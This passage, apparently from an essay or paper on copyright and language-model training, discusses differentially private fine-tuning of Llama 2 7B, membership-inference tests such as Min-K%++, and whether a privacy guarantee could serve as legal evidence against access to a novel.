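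They also trained Llama 2 7B further on mathematics abstracts and on short fiction, with ε between 5 and 50. Membership tests and reconstruction attempts succeeded less often on these models than on ordinary ones, whereas CP-k, the output check designed for near access-freeness, hardly helped. The membership test for text was Min-K%++, which barely beat guessing when other researchers tried it on a random split of the Pile. The low success rates are therefore weak evidence of how a better test would do, and the differential privacy proof matters more.

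Saha and colleagues suggest that a defendant could use such a guarantee as evidence against access. That goes too far because a company that trained on the novel still had a copy of it, which is also why near access-freeness fails as a defence. The guarantee means that nobody could tell from the model whether the company used the novel, so the novelist would have to ask for the training data to find out.
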